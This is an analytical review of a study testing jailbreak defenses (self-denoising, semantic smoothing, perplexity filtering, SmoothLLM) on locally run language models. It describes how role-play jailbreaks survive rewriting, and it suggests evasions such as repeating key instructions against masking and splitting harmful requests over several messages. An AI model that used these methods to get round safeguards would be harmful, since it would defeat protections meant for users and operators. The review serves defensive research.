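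Nevertheless, DeepSeek's rate rose from 0 to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma's rose from 0 to 4%. Gemma's rate was 5% with the perplexity filter, even though the perplexity detector flagged no prompts in 3,000 records. Pratap and colleagues list 11 cases in which a model did worse with a defense than without one, and five of them involve these two filters. They attribute every increase on the four resistant models to the defenses, which cannot be right if the filters work as they describe.

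DeepSeek's increase behind erase-and-check is the only one in the study that would remain statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The runs may have differed in some other way, such as sampling settings, prompt formatting or the judge's labels. The software may also have passed shortened prompts to the model instead of the originals.

Small changes under the front ends are therefore hard to interpret, including DeepSeek's four-point change under SmoothLLM. Phi-4's rise with self-denoising is also in doubt, because its rate fell by about as much, 13 points, with the perplexity filter. A secondary rule based on token ratios did filter some prompts and may explain part of that fall. Granite's rates with the two filters were 43% and 52%, well above its 28% with self-denoising.

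### Why a faithful rewrite keeps the attack

Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures of semantic smoothing and self-denoising to the same cause: a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a semantic jailbreak also preserves the attack. For example, if a story about an expert with no rules gets a model to answer, an accurate paraphrase tells the same story and can have the same effect.

Self-denoising produces the same result in a different way. At a mask rate of 30%, a ten-word sentence keeps about seven words. In a 400-token prompt, the persona, the setting and the instruction not to refuse usually each take up a sentence or more, often with some repetition, so random masking will rarely remove any of them completely. The model then has to write fluent text that fits the remaining 70%, and the original role-play fits best.

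The argument assumes that the rewrite is faithful and that the model responds to a prompt's meaning rather than its wording. When both are true, the front end changes nothing, and a larger vote doesn't help because every copy contains the same attack. Pratap and colleagues report that under semantic smoothing, the votes on a prompt's rewrites did tend to be all safe or all jailbroken, but they don't publish the counts.

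The second premise often fails. Optimized suffixes depend on exact wording, which is why paraphrasing works so well against them. Some fluent attacks seem to depend on it too. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, yet in the test by Ji and colleagues, self-denoising at the same 30% mask rate stopped 43 of 50 that had worked on the undefended model. Pratap and colleagues suggest that self-denoising's earlier successes came from attacks with unnatural strings of tokens, but they count PAIR among these. When wording matters, a rewrite can also help the attacker by turning a request that the model would refuse into one its safety training did not cover. Pratap and colleagues suggest this may explain the higher rates under semantic smoothing, although those increases may not be real.

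The first premise fails whenever a rewrite leaves something out. This can help the defender, because a summary that drops the fictional frame leaves a bare harmful request, which most chat models refuse. But it hurts people who need the frame, such as a novelist who asks for a scene narrated by a poisoner. A front end that strips the story would send the model a question about poison instead.

### The improvement on Granite

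Self-denoising lowered Granite's rate from about 56% to 28%, but the rate should have barely changed if the model simply rebuilt the attack. Pratap and colleagues say that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to let Granite refuse. That is plausible, but it implies that refilling does not always restore the attack. They nevertheless describe the effect as noise, comparing the vote to a coin flip that moves vulnerable models toward the middle.

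Voting alone is unlikely to have lowered Granite's average from 56% to 28%. Suppose that refilling had no effect, so that each copy of a prompt succeeded as often as the original. A vote over seven copies mainly lowers the success rate of prompts that work less than half the time. For the average to be 56%, many other prompts would have to work nearly every time, and the vote can't stop those. The vote would lower the average most if about 38% of the prompts always succeeded and the rest succeeded in 29% of attempts, and even then only to 45%. Granite's 28% is below that limit by more than sampling error would usually explain, which suggests that refilling stopped many of the copies from working. The calculation assumes that 56% was the right starting point, which the filter results make less certain.

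Refilling could stop a copy from working as an attack in several ways. Granite may have lost a key instruction among the roughly 120 missing tokens, as Pratap and colleagues suppose. It may have refused to fill in a prompt that looked harmful, much as GPT-3.5 sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. It may also have produced a muddled prompt and then a muddled answer. The judge scored only whether a reply complied in a meaningful way, so a confused reply would count as a success for the defense. Ji and colleagues excluded such replies from their scores. The explanation matters to ordinary users, because a model that garbles long prompts will garble harmless ones too. Reading a sample of Granite's refilled prompts would show which explanation is right.

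Software errors ended 43 of the 600 self-denoising runs, which adds some uncertainty because the paper does not report which models were affected. If the errors were spread evenly, about seven were in Granite's runs. Even if all seven runs would have been jailbreaks, Granite's rate would be about 33%, still far below 56%. The improvement would lose significance only if around half of the lost runs were Granite's and all of those would have been jailbreaks.

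### A conflicting result for semantic smoothing

The 2025 version of the SemanticSmooth paper includes a test against the same general kind of attack, and the defense did much better. Ji and colleagues used two sets of jailbreaks written by people: 50 prompts from DAN, a collection that circulated online, and 50 from StrongREJECT, a benchmark. Unlike the machine-made prompts in the same paper, nearly all of which had worked on the undefended Vicuna, these succeeded less than half the time. The attack success rates on Vicuna, in percent, were:

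| Defense | StrongREJECT prompts | DAN prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 42.7 |
| Ten spelling-corrected copies | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Ten rewrites, random types | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| Ten summaries | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Ten rewrites, trained selector | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Correcting the spelling barely alters a fluent prompt and stopped few attacks, while summarizing, which discards detail, stopped about two-thirds or more. So the protection seems to come from what the rewrite leaves out, as expected from the argument about faithful rewriting. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, only 11 to 15% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and the version with the trained selector reduced this to between 1 and 7%.

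The trained selector is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the two studies. Pratap and colleagues mention it when they describe semantic smoothing, but their configuration lists only seven "meaning-preserving copies per prompt". They describe no data or procedure for training a selector, and they don't say which types of rewriting the seven copies used. They most likely ran the defense without the selector, so their results are not evidence about the strongest version of semantic smoothing.

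The selector can't explain the whole difference. On Vicuna, choosing the rewriting at random still lowered the success rates by 40% and 47%. Reductions that large on Granite or Phi-4 would lie well outside the intervals calculated above. The studies also used different prompts, judges and models, any of which could matter. Newer models may follow instructions more closely and so rewrite more faithfully than Vicuna did. If so, this front end would get weaker against semantic jailbreaks as the models doing the rewriting improve. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require having Vicuna rewrite the prompts for Granite, and Granite rewrite them for Vicuna.

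### Limits of the prompts and the setting

The paper is a preprint. It lists an acceptance date in April 2026, but the conference name is still a template placeholder, so its review status is unclear.

Its prompts had circulated publicly, and developers may have trained their newer models to refuse them, which could be why four of the six models refused every one. If so, those refusals are weak evidence of how the models would handle role-play jailbreaks written from scratch. Pratap and colleagues do not break down the results by type of prompt, so it is unclear whether self-denoising helped Granite with personas, hypothetical scenarios or something else.

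The one prompt that the paper prints in full sets up a survival story with a cast of experts and ends by asking the model only to confirm briefly that it has understood. A model that agrees has said nothing harmful yet, but it may answer a harmful question in the next message. If most of the prompts end this way, the ASR in a single-turn test depends heavily on how the judge scores a reply such as "Understood". A rewrite could also turn the example question inside the story into a direct request, which would change what the test measures.

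Pratap and colleagues did not tune their prompts to any defense. Self-denoising's success on Granite might therefore disappear if an attacker repeated the key instructions throughout the prompt, so that random masking never hid them all. The team also used no optimized suffixes, so their data do not contradict the strong results that paraphrasing, self-denoising and semantic smoothing achieved against suffixes designed for an undefended model.

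They also did not measure how any of the three front ends affects harmless prompts, or how long each takes to run. Running time matters more on a single workstation than in a data center. Ji and colleagues timed semantic smoothing with its selector on suffix-attacked prompts for Vicuna. A prompt took 51.4 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.7 seconds without a defense. Four GPUs in parallel cut this to 3.4 seconds, but few people running a model at home have four.

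The paper advises operators of local models to choose the model before the wrapper, and the data support this for public single-message jailbreaks. Granite complied with at least 28% of the prompts under every defense, while Gemma, OLMo and Qwen complied with none under any of the three front ends. But a model's refusals in this test did not predict its behavior in a conversation. When Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests over four messages, with only a conversation monitor as protection, DeepSeek complied in 75.7% of conversations, Qwen in 34.9%, Gemma in 21.0% and OLMo in 5.0%. They did not run self-denoising, semantic smoothing or SmoothLLM on these conversations. A front end that rewrites one message at a time would have little to remove, because each message can look harmless by itself.
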